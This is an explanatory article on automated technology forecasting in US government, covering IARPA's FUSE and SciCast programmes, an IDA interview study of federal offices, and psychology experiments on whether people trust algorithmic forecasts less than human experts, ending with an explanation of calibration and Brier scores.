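# Trust, burden of proof and human review in automated technology forecasting for policy

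## How automated technology forecasts reach government decisions

A technology forecast is a prediction of a technology's future characteristics or applications, usually within a stated period. Governments want them because many of their decisions take effect years later. A research agency chooses which fields to fund long before the results arrive. An export-control office judges which new products could serve a foreign military, and defence officials write requirements for equipment whose components nobody has built yet. Forecasting is based on the idea that advanced technologies have precursors that people can find in time to act.

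In *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government*, Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research institute that serves the US government, found that most federal technology forecasting involved no automation. At the Government Accountability Office, which briefs Congress on new technologies, librarians searched the literature and staff consulted specialists. In automated forecasting, software produces the forecast from data without a person judging each case. An analyst then usually interprets the information and reports it to a decision-maker, the official who funds, regulates or acts. Decision-makers range from programme managers to agency heads and legislators. The arrangement has a human in the loop when a person must interpret or approve the software's output before anyone uses it.

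### FUSE: forecasts from papers and patents

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research on difficult problems for the US intelligence agencies, ran two programmes on technology forecasting in the 2010s. The first was Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE). In answers to prospective bidders, IARPA (2010) expected FUSE to run from early 2011 to early 2016. It announced the programme to the public in September 2011 (IARPA, 2011).

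The FUSE program's manager, Dewey Murdick, had been an intelligence analyst. In *FUSE Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, Murdick (2010) told potential contractors that assessing a single technical area took months, covered only selected literature and left no systematic audit trail. He therefore wanted software that could assess every technical area within 24 hours of computation and repeat the exercise monthly. The literature included about 55 million publications and 6 million patents in English, plus large collections in German, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese.

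The system was to work in five steps:

1. Software reads the full text of each document and extracts what Murdick called observables: people, places, dates, methods, the section a sentence belongs to, the tone in which one paper cites another.
2. It combines these observables across related documents into features.
3. It follows each feature over time and marks the landmarks in the curve, such as an inflection point, a maximum or a plateau.
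4. Statistical models convert patterns of landmarks into scores for indicators of emergence.
5. The scores rank technical areas in a queue, and an analyst who opens an entry can inspect the evidence behind it.

The indicators tracked whether something had triggered a new capability, whether the capability was maturing, and whether anyone had applied it. Murdick's example was the DNA microarray, a chip that measures the activity of many genes at once. Its inventors filed a patent application in June 1989 and published in *Science* in February 1991. The company Affymetrix had a product by 1994, and researchers agreed on a standard for sharing the data in 2002. FUSE was a bet that software could detect the early part of such a sequence without hindsight. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, gave two more examples of signals in AFCEA's *Decoding the Future for National Security*. Scientists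 begin to cite a small group of papers increasingly often, and they stop spelling out an acronym because everyone in the field knows it.

The items the system ranked changed over time. An archived version of IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* describes it as ranking groups of related documents, in English and at least two other languages. IARPA later described it as ranking technical terms instead, in English and Chinese. By the time of the IDA study, FUSE made a narrow forecast of which phrases of one to four words would appear more often within the next two to three years.

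That narrowing makes a forecast easy to check, because anyone can count the phrase three years later. But a rise in the phrase means only that researchers are writing more about something. The analyst still has to work out for the funder what the technology will cost, what it will do and who will use it. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues also point out in the IDA study that a technology often changes its name as it moves from laboratory to product, and that the old name can vanish from the literature. A phrase count can therefore fall even when the technology is doing very well.

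The programme's original targets were also a test of whether the software directed analysts' attention sensibly. Murdick planned to have experts judge the top entries in each queue, and by the end of the second phase they were to rate more than 80% of those entries "High Priority for Review", which he explained as worth looking at. A queue could meet this target and still contain many technologies that later came to nothing.

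Analysts were part of FUSE from the start. Murdick told Federal News Network that the aim was to augment analysts' work, not to replace them. Computers would scan the published literature, and people would do what people do well. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers That Help Search Out*, Deborah McGuinness, whose group there joined the project, described the same division of labour, in which the system finds the trends and human analysts then study them. Her group's task was to make the process transparent. Murdick had already asked in a 2010 presentation for a way to understand the "black boxes", meaning models whose inner workings a user cannot inspect. The same presentation put human user interfaces out of scope, which looks like a mistake given what potential users later told IDA.

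### ForeST: forecasts from a crowd of experts

IARPA's second programme, Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), ran from June 2013 to June 2015. It instead collected the judgments of thousands of scientists and engineers through SciCast, a public website operated by George Mason University. People judged every question and the software only combined their answers, so the forecasts were not strictly automated. SciCast is relevant here because it also gave officials a number from a system, which raised the same problem of who would act on it.

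SciCast was a prediction market. George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014) gives the example of a question about whether Amazon would use drones for commercial package delivery by the end of 2017. At launch, the market's forecast was slightly above 50%. A participant who thought that was too high could enter a lower figure, and the system would adjust the combined forecast.

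Markets of this type reward participants through a scoring rule. If a participant moves the market from 50% to 40% under a logarithmic rule and the event does not happen, the participant earns the logarithm of 0.60/0.50, or about 0.18 points. If the event happens, the participant loses about 0.22 points, based on the logarithm of 0.40/0.50. Someone who believes the probability is 40% expects a small gain from this move, and a move to any other figure would have a lower expected return. The rule therefore encourages honest estimates, and over time it gives more influence to people who are often right.

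SciCast's designers also wanted forecasts of linked events. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) sets out the mathematics and gives an example from elections. A trader may know little about who will win Ohio or Pennsylvania but a lot about how likely the same party is to win both. Technological developments are often linked too, such as a cheaper component and the product that needs it. A market that accepts only separate bets cannot use what traders know about these links.

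According to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*, more than 10,000 people took part and the site carried over 700 questions, among them the retail price of Google Glass and the date of the first working graphene nano-antenna. IARPA claimed accuracy up to 40% better than existing benchmarks. Some of the questions came from government agencies and some from the public. Others came from indicators in papers and patents, and IARPA's *ForeST* describes the programme as building directly on FUSE. The two approaches were meant to feed each other, with software noticing that a field was stirring and people then estimating what would come of it. (The IDA study dates SciCast from November 2014, but the university had announced the launch in January of that year.)

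### From the tool to the decision-maker

IARPA then commissioned the IDA study with its own products in mind. It wanted to know whether a technology forecast ever directly determined a government decision or only served as background. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues found no case in which the decision-maker also worked closely with a forecasting tool.

The shortest chain found between data and decision had two people. One collected data, created or used a forecast and analysed it, and the other made the decision. Often a third person did the analysis, and larger organisations had both a lower and a higher decision-maker. The Pentagon's Office of Technical Intelligence had one of these longer chains. An interpreter combined the output of an automated process with the views of subject-matter experts and gave the result to a decision-maker, such as the office's director, who passed it to a higher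 one, such as the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

A forecast usually changes on its way from the tool to the agency head, because each person who handles it can add information. A FUSE output is a prediction that a phrase will become more common. An analyst uses it to judge that a field deserves attention, a programme manager uses that judgment to propose funding, and the agency head sees the proposal. Even inside the agencies that produced forecasts, respondents regarded them as a way to stay aware of developments rather than as a specific input to a decision.

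Forecasts made by people also go through several stages of review. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality ran the most structured manual system in the study. Medical librarians searched journals and press releases every day, analysts nominated topics, a larger group voted on them, and internal and external experts reviewed the profiles of those that won a majority. In the Commerce Department's export-control process, a committee of specialists cut 20 to 30 candidate technologies to six before an assistant secretary saw the list. Other people thus ordinarily review government forecasts, but when a machine makes the forecast, the reviewers have no colleague they can question about it.

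### What officials told the IDA researchers

The researchers interviewed staff at eleven federal offices between June 2015 and March 2016. No list of federal forecasters existed from which to draw a random sample, so they used respondent-driven sampling, starting with members of an existing community of practice on technology watch and horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of change) and asking them to suggest others. The interviews were semi-structured. The interviewers used the same core guide for every respondent and added questions to suit the person's role. They did not define technology forecasting because they wanted to learn what the term meant to the people using it.

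The table sets out the eleven offices as Sylak-Glassman and colleagues describe them. The horizons are those the authors assigned.

| Office | What its forecasts inform | Horizon | Automated tools at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIA, Directorate of Science and Technology | Intelligence technology | 0–5 years | Commercial data analytics |
| Energy Information Administration | Energy policy and investment | Up to 30 years | A model that forecasts energy, not technology |
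| Defense Threat Reduction Agency, research directorate | Research against weapons of mass destruction | 0–5 years, hoping for 5–20 | Exploring trend analysis |
| Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Basic research grants | 5–20 years | Analysis of publications, no prediction |
| Office of Technical Intelligence (Pentagon) | Defence research investment | 5–20 years | Data analytics, no prediction |
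| National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering | Medical research grants | 5–20 years | Text mapping, no prediction |
| Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality | Health research and coverage | 0–5 years | Search alerts only |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Export controls | 0–5 years | None |
| Government Accountability Office | Briefings to Congress | 0–5 years | None |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence, acquisition office | Intelligence research investment | Not assigned | Commercial tools for watching technologies |
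| Navy Strategic Studies Group | Naval warfare concepts | Not assigned | Not described |

None of the offices had an automated technology forecast in regular use. Almost all respondents relied heavily on subject-matter experts for their view of the future, and many relied on nothing else. They usually explained that they trusted human judgment more than data or models. Many said they would use a computer-generated forecast, if at all, to verify or support what a trusted expert already thought. This is a weak role for a forecasting tool, because the forecast can't correct an expert's mistakes if it counts only when the two agree.

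Accountability explains part of this. Several respondents said that analysts risk their credibility whenever they bring information to a decision-maker. One observed that nobody can question a computer model or hold it accountable for a bad decision as they could a person. Analysts also worried about what might happen if a forecast circulated without the context they would have supplied. Respondents at the Office of Technical Intelligence said that, in their experience, people trust people rather than tools.

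These reasons concern the analyst's position, and would still hold if automated forecasts proved fairly accurate. An analyst who passes on a machine's forecast is accountable for its errors without having made the judgment. If a human expert is wrong, the analyst can at least say whom they consulted and why that person seemed reliable.

Respondents wanted a transparent tool rather than a black box, with an audit trail that would let an analyst see the data and the method and defend both to a superior. Sylak-Glassman and colleagues concluded that users would probably reject factors that predict well but make no intuitive sense, and that this limits how complex a tool can be. A developer may therefore have to give up some predictive power to get a forecast used at all. FUSE had promised auditable evidence since 2010, so its designers had foreseen the objection, but an evidence trail running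 through millions of documents in several languages is not the same as a reason an analyst can give in a meeting.

The study is inconsistent about whether respondents feared being replaced. It reports that the Air Force respondents mentioned a fear that a forecasting tool would replace a programme officer. Its general discussion, however, says that respondents did not acknowledge such a concern and presents it as the authors' own conjecture, reasoning that an analyst's job is to gather information and judge its implications, and that an automated forecast does the judging. The fear is plausible, but the interviews don't show how common it was or whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

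Most respondents wanted help keeping up with the present, and relatively few were interested in tools that predict the future. Many said they were overwhelmed by the volume of new literature or worked in fields that moved faster than they could read. The respondent at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence could see machines sorting information for an analyst but not creating insight, and could not identify a step in the decision chain where an automated technology forecast would enter. A respondent from the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested something in between, an alert that would sound when foreign buyers had acquired a certain number of companies in one sector. Such a tool reports only on the past and present, and the analyst makes the judgment about the future when choosing the threshold.

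Sylak-Glassman and colleagues suggest that summaries also appeal to officials because they already work with them and know where a better one would fit. The researchers do not discuss a second advantage, which is that readers can check a summary against its sources the same afternoon, whereas they must decide whether to trust a forecast for 2030 long before they can check it.

### The "burden of proof" remark

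In the study's interview at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which then oversaw more than 1,200 basic research grants, respondents said a forecast should be a hypothesis to test and not the final word. They wanted a human in the loop to interpret results for policymakers, because the "burden of proof is so much higher on machines". They said that lack of trust was a barrier to using the tools and that trust has to be earned at the management level. One way to earn it was to show a forecast's uncertainty, so that the wrong message did not reach higher decision-makers.

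That phrase combines two ideas. The burden of proof is one party's duty to supply evidence before others accept a claim, and the standard of proof is how much evidence that party must supply, which can be higher or lower. The Air Force respondents seem to have meant both that the tool's advocates must make the case and that they must make a stronger case than a human expert would need to.

The speakers' office had looked at an actual technology-forecasting system, which most of the other offices had not. It had asked IDA's science policy institute to evaluate FUSE for its programme managers. Still, this is one interview at one office, and the speakers were giving their beliefs about their own institution. Nobody in the study compared how much evidence an official demanded from a machine with how much the same official demanded from a person.

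Some respondents, by contrast, expressed extreme trust in automated tools and preferred them because they considered software free of human prejudice. Even in the Air Force interview, respondents said that advocates of automated methods saw them as a check on cognitive bias and a way to lend credibility to decisions. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency was dissatisfied with its own human process, which its respondents called anecdotal and lacking in rigour. They insisted that a tool be transparent and analytically sound, but would have accepted any certainty above 50%. That is a remarkably low standard of proof, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that government as a whole holds machines to a higher one.

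The interview sample started with people already interested in horizon scanning and grew through their contacts, and it is not presented as covering all federal users. The paper does not give the number of people interviewed, so readers cannot tell how many "almost all" and "relatively few" refer to. IARPA, which paid for the work, was also the developer hoping to find customers, although that would, if anything, have favoured a more positive account of automated forecasts than the one it received.

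Two further limits matter more for the question of proof. First, few respondents used automated tools, so their distrust was mostly an expectation about tools they had not tried, and it might have weakened or grown with use. Second, according to a footnote, users had no way to quantify the accuracy of their current methods, so they had no strong view on how accurate a tool should be. An office that has never scored its experts cannot know whether a machine does better or worse, and it has no baseline for setting the machine a fair standard.

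### Tools since the interviews

The software the offices had in 2015 and 2016 mostly organised documents. The biomedical imaging institute used IN-SPIRE, a program from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that displays documents on similar topics close together. The Office of Technical Intelligence was building a web tool for technology watch and horizon scanning, to spot fields that would matter to the military in 10 to 20 years, but the tool did not make predictions at the time of the study. The CIA's venture fund, In-Q-Tel, was looking at companies such as Recorded Future, which applied machine learning to forecasting.

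These interviews predate the large language models that can now summarise a body of papers on request, which is close to what most respondents said they wanted. The 2016 inventory is therefore a poor guide to the tools analysts use in 2026, though it may be a better guide to the objections to them. A language model's summary is easier to fit into the existing chain than a forecast, but the analyst who passes it upward is still responsible for it and still needs to see where each statement came from.

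Defence researchers have also continued to develop automated methods like those of FUSE. In a 2024 paper, Dolamic, Jang-Jaccard and colleagues at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, describe a system that uses patents, publications and Wikipedia page views to score technologies on novelty, growth, impact and coherence. They chose public data because existing approaches often depend on closed commercial datasets and human experts, which makes them expensive and slow. Murdick made much the same complaint to his contractors in 2010. The paper presents a research method and is not evidence that Swiss officials fund or buy anything based on its scores.

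## Whether people demand more proof from machines than from experts

The Air Force respondents believed that machines face a higher burden of proof. Psychologists have come closer than the IDA researchers to testing this belief. In a typical experiment, they give people a forecast, vary whether it seems to come from a person or a machine, and record how far people act on it. The results conflict, partly because "burden of proof" can mean at least three things, and an experiment on one may be uninformative about the others.

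### Burden, standard and forgiveness

In court, the side with the burden of proof loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The same test works for forecasts when officials think a machine and an expert are equally good. If they regularly use the expert's forecast, they are placing the burden of proof on the machine.

The standard of proof is the amount of evidence people require before they act on a forecast. If officials would act on an expert's forecasts once they learned that 65% of the expert's past forecasts came true, but would require 80% from a machine, their standard for the machine is 15 percentage points higher. Researchers would have to vary the evidence to find such thresholds, but most of them keep it the same and change only whether the advice is labeled as coming from a person or a machine.

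Changing only the label on a piece of advice can show whether people demand more proof from machines than from experts, but not how much more. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. The only independent predictor of how much weight people gave to advice was information suggesting that the adviser was good. So if people discount identical advice more when it is labelled as a machine's, the machine would probably need better evidence for its advice to get equal weight.

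To show that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than an expert's, a researcher has to measure reliance on each before and after similar errors and compare the drops in reliance. Measuring reliance only afterwards isn't enough, because people may have had different expectations of the two to begin with.

An official could have one of these attitudes without the others. For instance, an official might trust a new forecasting tool immediately but drop it after its first serious error. More evidence at the outset would make little difference to that official.

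### The same forecast with two labels

Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, tested how the stated source of advice affects stock-price forecasts. Participants first made their own forecasts. The researchers then gave two groups the same advice, a single figure and a range, but told one group that it came from a human expert and the other that it came from a statistical method. Participants could then adjust their forecasts.

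The advice made both groups' forecasts more accurate and their ranges better calibrated, meaning that the ranges contained the true price about as often as they should. But people discounted the same advice much more when they thought it was statistical, so its quality can't explain the difference. This is direct evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to give a forecast less weight because a machine made it, even when it is at least as accurate as the human alternative. It also suggests that people hold machines to a higher standard.

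In a second study, each participant received advice from two sources. Advice from two statistical methods influenced participants as much as advice from two experts. But when participants heard from one of each, they paid much more attention to the expert. The first finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which people discounted a statistical method even though they had no expert to compare it with. The mixed condition is more relevant to government, because almost every office in the IDA study already consulted specialists and would therefore usually use a forecasting tool alongside an expert.

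A more recent experiment on financial forecasts found a smaller gap. Klement, who writes an investing newsletter, describes a 2024 study in which Francesco Stradi and Gertjan Verdickt asked some 3,400 Americans to forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next twelve months. Participants then read a forecast of 5% from Goldman Sachs analysts, from the same analysts using AI tools, or from an AI model alone. Participants rated the unaided analysts slightly more credible than either alternative, but more sophisticated investors and people who knew more about AI trusted the machine more than the analysts. The AI-only version did not mention Goldman Sachs, which may account for part of its lower rating.

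### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They measured how much weight people gave to advice by dividing the change in a person's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, hears 163 and settles on 156.5 has given the advice a weight of 50%.

In their first three experiments, the advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, so the researchers could truthfully describe the same number as the work of other people or of an algorithm. In further versions, the human adviser was a single other participant.

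| Task | Participants | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithmic advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 30% | 45% |
| Forecast songs' positions in the music chart | 215 | 21% | 37% |
| Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 26% | 38% |
| Guess the weight again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 35% | 50% |
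| Make a visual estimate, knowing how many people's answers produced the advice | 671 | 24% | 34% |

The standardised differences that the researchers reported for these tasks were between 0.33 and 0.44 standard deviations, which is moderate for this kind of work. When another 52 people could choose their adviser, 39 chose the algorithm. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision-making, to predict the result of the dating experiment. The academics evidently thought aversion to algorithms was more general than it was. On average, they expected people to give human advice 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice, but people gave it about 12 points less.

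These results suggest that people don't always demand more proof from machines. Participants tended to favour the algorithm even though they knew nothing about how well either source had performed. However, the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so this comparison differs from that of an official who prefers a respected materials scientist to a program that counts phrases in papers.

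The last row of the table bears on the standard of proof because the algorithm had much better evidence behind it than the human adviser. Participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm had used the answers of 314 people. To minimise error, they should have given one other person's guess a weight of 50% and the average of 314 guesses a weight of 100%. The weights they gave were 26 points too low for the person and 66 points too low for the algorithm.

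The song experiment suggests that people undervalue the averaging of many opinions whether or not a machine does it, which may explain what looks like a heavy penalty on the machine. Participants in that experiment gave a weight of only 21% to human advice described as drawn from 275 people.

### After people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies, with 2,367 participants in total, that let people see how accurate the forecasts were before choosing between them. In three of the studies, people in a university laboratory used information from MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the other two, online participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

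A statistical model built from the same kinds of information was more accurate in every study. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model when forecasting for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. In four of the studies, the researchers divided participants into groups that saw the model's past results, the human's, both or neither; in the remaining study, everyone saw both. Participants then chose whether the model's or the human's forecasts would determine their bonus.

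People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The 741 people who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 610 of them had seen it do better than the human. The effect was larger in the two student studies that compared groups, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.23, than in the two airline studies, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.15. These correlations were converted from the published test statistics, and 0 means no effect while 1 means the largest possible effect. Among people who had seen the model do better than the human, the effect was still statistically significant in three of these four studies.

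The paper's central claim is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person. Participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The table shows how much lower confidence was among those who had seen a forecaster's results than among those who had seen none.

| Study | Human rival | Drop in confidence in the model | Drop in confidence in the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
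| MBA students, 361 people | The participant | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Airline passengers, 410 people | The participant | 0.06 | None (a rise of 0.05) |
| Airline passengers repeated, 1,036 people | The participant | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| MBA students, 354 people | Another participant | 0.44 | 0.32 |

In the first three rows, people were easier on themselves than on the model. The last row is closest to an official's choice between a tool and somebody else's judgment. There, the two drops in confidence differ by only 0.12, which could easily be due to chance with about 90 people in each group. People in that study did penalise the model, becoming less willing to bet on it after watching it. But the confidence ratings don't clearly show that they forgave a stranger much more readily than a machine.

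In the first study, people who had seen no results guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of a student's true position 47% of the time. People who had watched the model guessed 28%. The actual rate, calculated from the bonuses, was about 18%, so watching the model made people's beliefs about it more accurate. People also started with a lower opinion of their own forecasts than of the model's, so their opinion of their own had less room to drop.

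Participants who had seen both sets of results in this study still expected the model to be right more often than they would be, 37% of the time compared with 32%. Yet across the studies, most people who had watched the model perform made the mistake of betting on the human. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who expressed equal confidence in the two chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform.

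This is the clearest sign in these experiments that the machine bears the burden of proof, since people chose the human when the two were tied. It is not conclusive, because in four of the five studies participants were choosing between the machine and their own forecasts. People may back their own forecasts because they enjoy making them, or because they would rather lose money through their own mistake than through someone else's. Neither motive would apply to an agency head choosing between a consultant's forecast and a computer's.

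Participants' answers also suggest why an algorithm's errors might count for more. They thought people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, while the model was better at weighing information consistently. Someone who believes a model can't learn will expect it to repeat its errors.

### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people had seen errors explains much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were about equally divided. The aversion developed after people saw results. When Logg and colleagues ran the airline task themselves without showing anyone past results, most of their 403 participants chose the algorithm.

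How soon people see a forecasting tool fail depends partly on how far ahead it forecasts. Nobody will know for years whether a forecast for 2035 was right, so people may trust a long-range tool as they do other algorithms they haven't seen fail. A tool that makes hundreds of short-range forecasts, as FUSE did when it predicted which phrases would become more common, will soon have a visible list of misses. It could therefore lose its users sooner than the long-range tool, even if it is more accurate.

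People's willingness to choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. In the same airline experiment, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. Their confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both conditions, but they had more confidence in themselves than in another participant. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore ordinary faith in one's own judgment. A programme officer whose own forecast the tool would replace is in the position of the people who chose the algorithm less often, unlike a director who has to pick between the officer's report and the tool's.

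The main reason the remaining findings conflict is probably that some studies compared the algorithm with an expert and others did not. Participants favored an expert over a statistical method in Önkal and colleagues' 2009 experiments, but favored an algorithm over ordinary participants in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. Logg and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation for an operation more often than a computer's. They observe that nobody knows how much weight a single expert's advice deserves, so preferring the doctor may not be an error. The same difficulty applies to technology forecasts, because the offices that use experts have rarely scored the experts' forecasts.

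The type of task does not fully explain when people prefer a machine's advice to a person's. In some earlier studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, but Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even for romantic attraction. Results also went in opposite directions for stock prices and chart positions, although both are numerical forecasts with a definite answer.

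People also differ in whether they choose a human or an algorithm. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings from varied settings in which people were about equally divided between the two. After learning something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it, and a significant number did not move at all. Developers seem able to meet the first group's standard of proof. It is less clear what would satisfy the second group, and an average over both groups would describe neither well.

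### Recent reviews and generative AI

Most of these experiments used a simple statistical model or just the word "algorithm". A language model, by contrast, can give reasons and answer questions, so an analyst can at least try to cross-examine it. This might weaken the preference for people.

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises for policymakers a meta-analysis of advice from generative AI. The researchers separated bystanders, who evaluate advice without acting on it, from decision-makers, who have to choose whether to follow it, and found a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions. This distinction is useful for government because an official who tells an interviewer that an AI forecast looks credible is a bystander, and may behave differently when asked to spend money on it. However, the evidence concerns consumers and covers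 many kinds of advice besides forecasts.

Another review, *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), suggests that algorithm aversion is not fixed. It combines 32 experiments on ways of reducing this aversion and reports a modest overall improvement (an effect of 0.23). If a small change in how people encounter an algorithm can alter how much they rely on it, the higher standard they apply to it depends at least partly on the circumstances of use, and developers can lower that standard without making the forecasts more accurate.

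### Evidence from officials and soldiers

The last experiment by Logg and colleagues included the participants most similar to the people in the IDA study. They were 70 national security professionals, mostly government staff or contractors, whom a US government employee helped recruit through national security email lists. The researchers compared them with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and estimated the probability of three events, including a Western government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016. They then received advice from people or from an algorithm and could revise their answers.

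The online workers gave more weight to the algorithm, as in the earlier experiments. The professionals heavily discounted both kinds of advice. If these 70 people are typical, national security staff demand strong proof for any forecast but their own, which advocates of machine forecasting may mistake for prejudice against machines. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference in how the professionals weighed the two sources. The groups also differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men.

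Logg and colleagues argue that the professionals' stubbornness made their forecasts less accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Their version runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The online workers scored better than the professionals when given algorithmic advice, and about the same when given human advice.

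But this comparison depends on only three events, and the advice varied in quality. It scored 0.08 on a question about Tesla's sales and 0.42 on the timing of Brexit. Its worst score was 1.55 on the cyberattack question, where it gave a 12% chance to something that then happened. A professional who ignored the advice on that question did not necessarily make a mistake.

Practising forecasters in Turkey trusted statistical forecasts and other people's forecasts about equally. *Trusting Forecasts* (Önkal, Gönül and De Baets, 2019) reports a survey of 134 people from the researchers' professional networks, about a quarter of whom worked in the defence industry and 15% in the public sector. On a five-point scale, their average trust was 3.51 in statistical forecasts and 3.54 in other people's. Giving a rating takes little effort, and the respondents did not have to act on any forecast. Even so,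 people who thought that machines had far more to prove would presumably have rated statistical forecasts lower.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants were given a military task in which they had to identify aircraft with the help of a human or AI adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more experience tended towards automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. This tendency levelled off among the most experienced.

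If the pattern holds for officials, an office could become too trusting soon after it stops being too sceptical. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how competent they said the advisers were, which affected how people used the advice. This is close to the experiment needed to measure a standard of proof, because it varies the evidence for both humans and machines. But their main findings concern who relies on AI, not how much more testing an AI needs than a person before people rely on it equally.

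Horowitz and Kahn thought the general public a fair substitute for military personnel because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to differ at identifying aircraft. The later paper *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. They ran the same experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, where 236 of the 529 invited cadets took part. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, meaning that it corresponded more closely to how good the algorithm's advice was.

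Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the result, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets responded, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. The result is still a reason not to infer officials' attitudes from surveys of the public. It also gives no sign that military culture makes people unusually suspicious of machines.

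There are anecdotes on both sides, so they don't settle the matter. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003, in which operators followed an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

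None of these experiments tested senior officials or used technology forecasts. The cadets have not yet had to defend a budget, and identifying an aircraft takes seconds and has a checkable answer. An agency head who funds a research field based on a forecast may wait ten years to learn whether it was right, and has to justify the decision to Congress in the meantime. The Air Force respondents may well have described their own office correctly, especially since a forecasting tool there would have had to compete with trusted specialists. But their remark is too broad as a claim about how people in general treat machines.

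A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give programme managers and agency heads the same forecast, for example that a type of battery will fall below a certain price by 2030, and attribute it to either a named specialist or a computer program. They could vary the track record given for each source and ask the officials to make a funding decision they would have to defend to a superior. Comparing the track records officials required before acting on each source's forecast would show how much more proof, if any, they wanted from the computer program.

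## What proof a technology forecast can offer

An official who wants evidence before relying on a forecasting tool will probably ask how accurate its past forecasts were. Few technology forecasters, human or machine, have a track record that could show whether they are reliable, because many forecasts are too vague to score and the rest can take decades to check.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring requires a resolvable question, meaning that people will agree on its answer after a stated date. SciCast's question about Amazon's drones had a clear deadline, but descriptions of what it asked differed. George Mason University described it as a question about commercial deliveries. *SciCast* (Laskey, Hanson and colleagues, 2015), a presentation on the market's design, described it as a question about whether Amazon would deliver its first package by drone. A single trial delivery could settle the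 second version, but people could still disagree about whether it counted as commercial.

A forecast of a quantity needs a range with a stated probability. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* forecasts that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. Anyone can compare this with actual costs. But the range shows the expected error and is not a confidence interval, so readers don't know how often costs should fall inside it. If a forecaster gives many 90% ranges, readers can check whether outcomes fall outside them much more than 10% of the time, which would suggest the forecaster was overconfident.

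This kind of counting measures calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts at each level of probability. One point on SciCast's calibration chart came from a single forecast. Laskey and colleagues noted that someone had briefly pushed that forecast to the top of its range and then moved it back.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of the technologies on a list will succeed, a forecaster who gives every one of them a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between them. The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling the cases apart as well as for calibration.

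Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a battery will reach a target price, a 60% chance that a drug will win approval and a 30% chance that a laboratory will build a working prototype of a new engine. Only the battery succeeds. Counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09. Their average, about 0.16, is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Logg and colleagues used a version of the score that doubles these figures. On a longer list where 30% of the items succeed, a forecaster who gives every item a 30% chance scores 0.21. A second forecaster, who correctly gives half the items a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance, scores 0.17.

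Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Someone who answers only questions about very unlikely events can get close to a perfect score by assigning each event a probability near zero.

### Why proof takes so long

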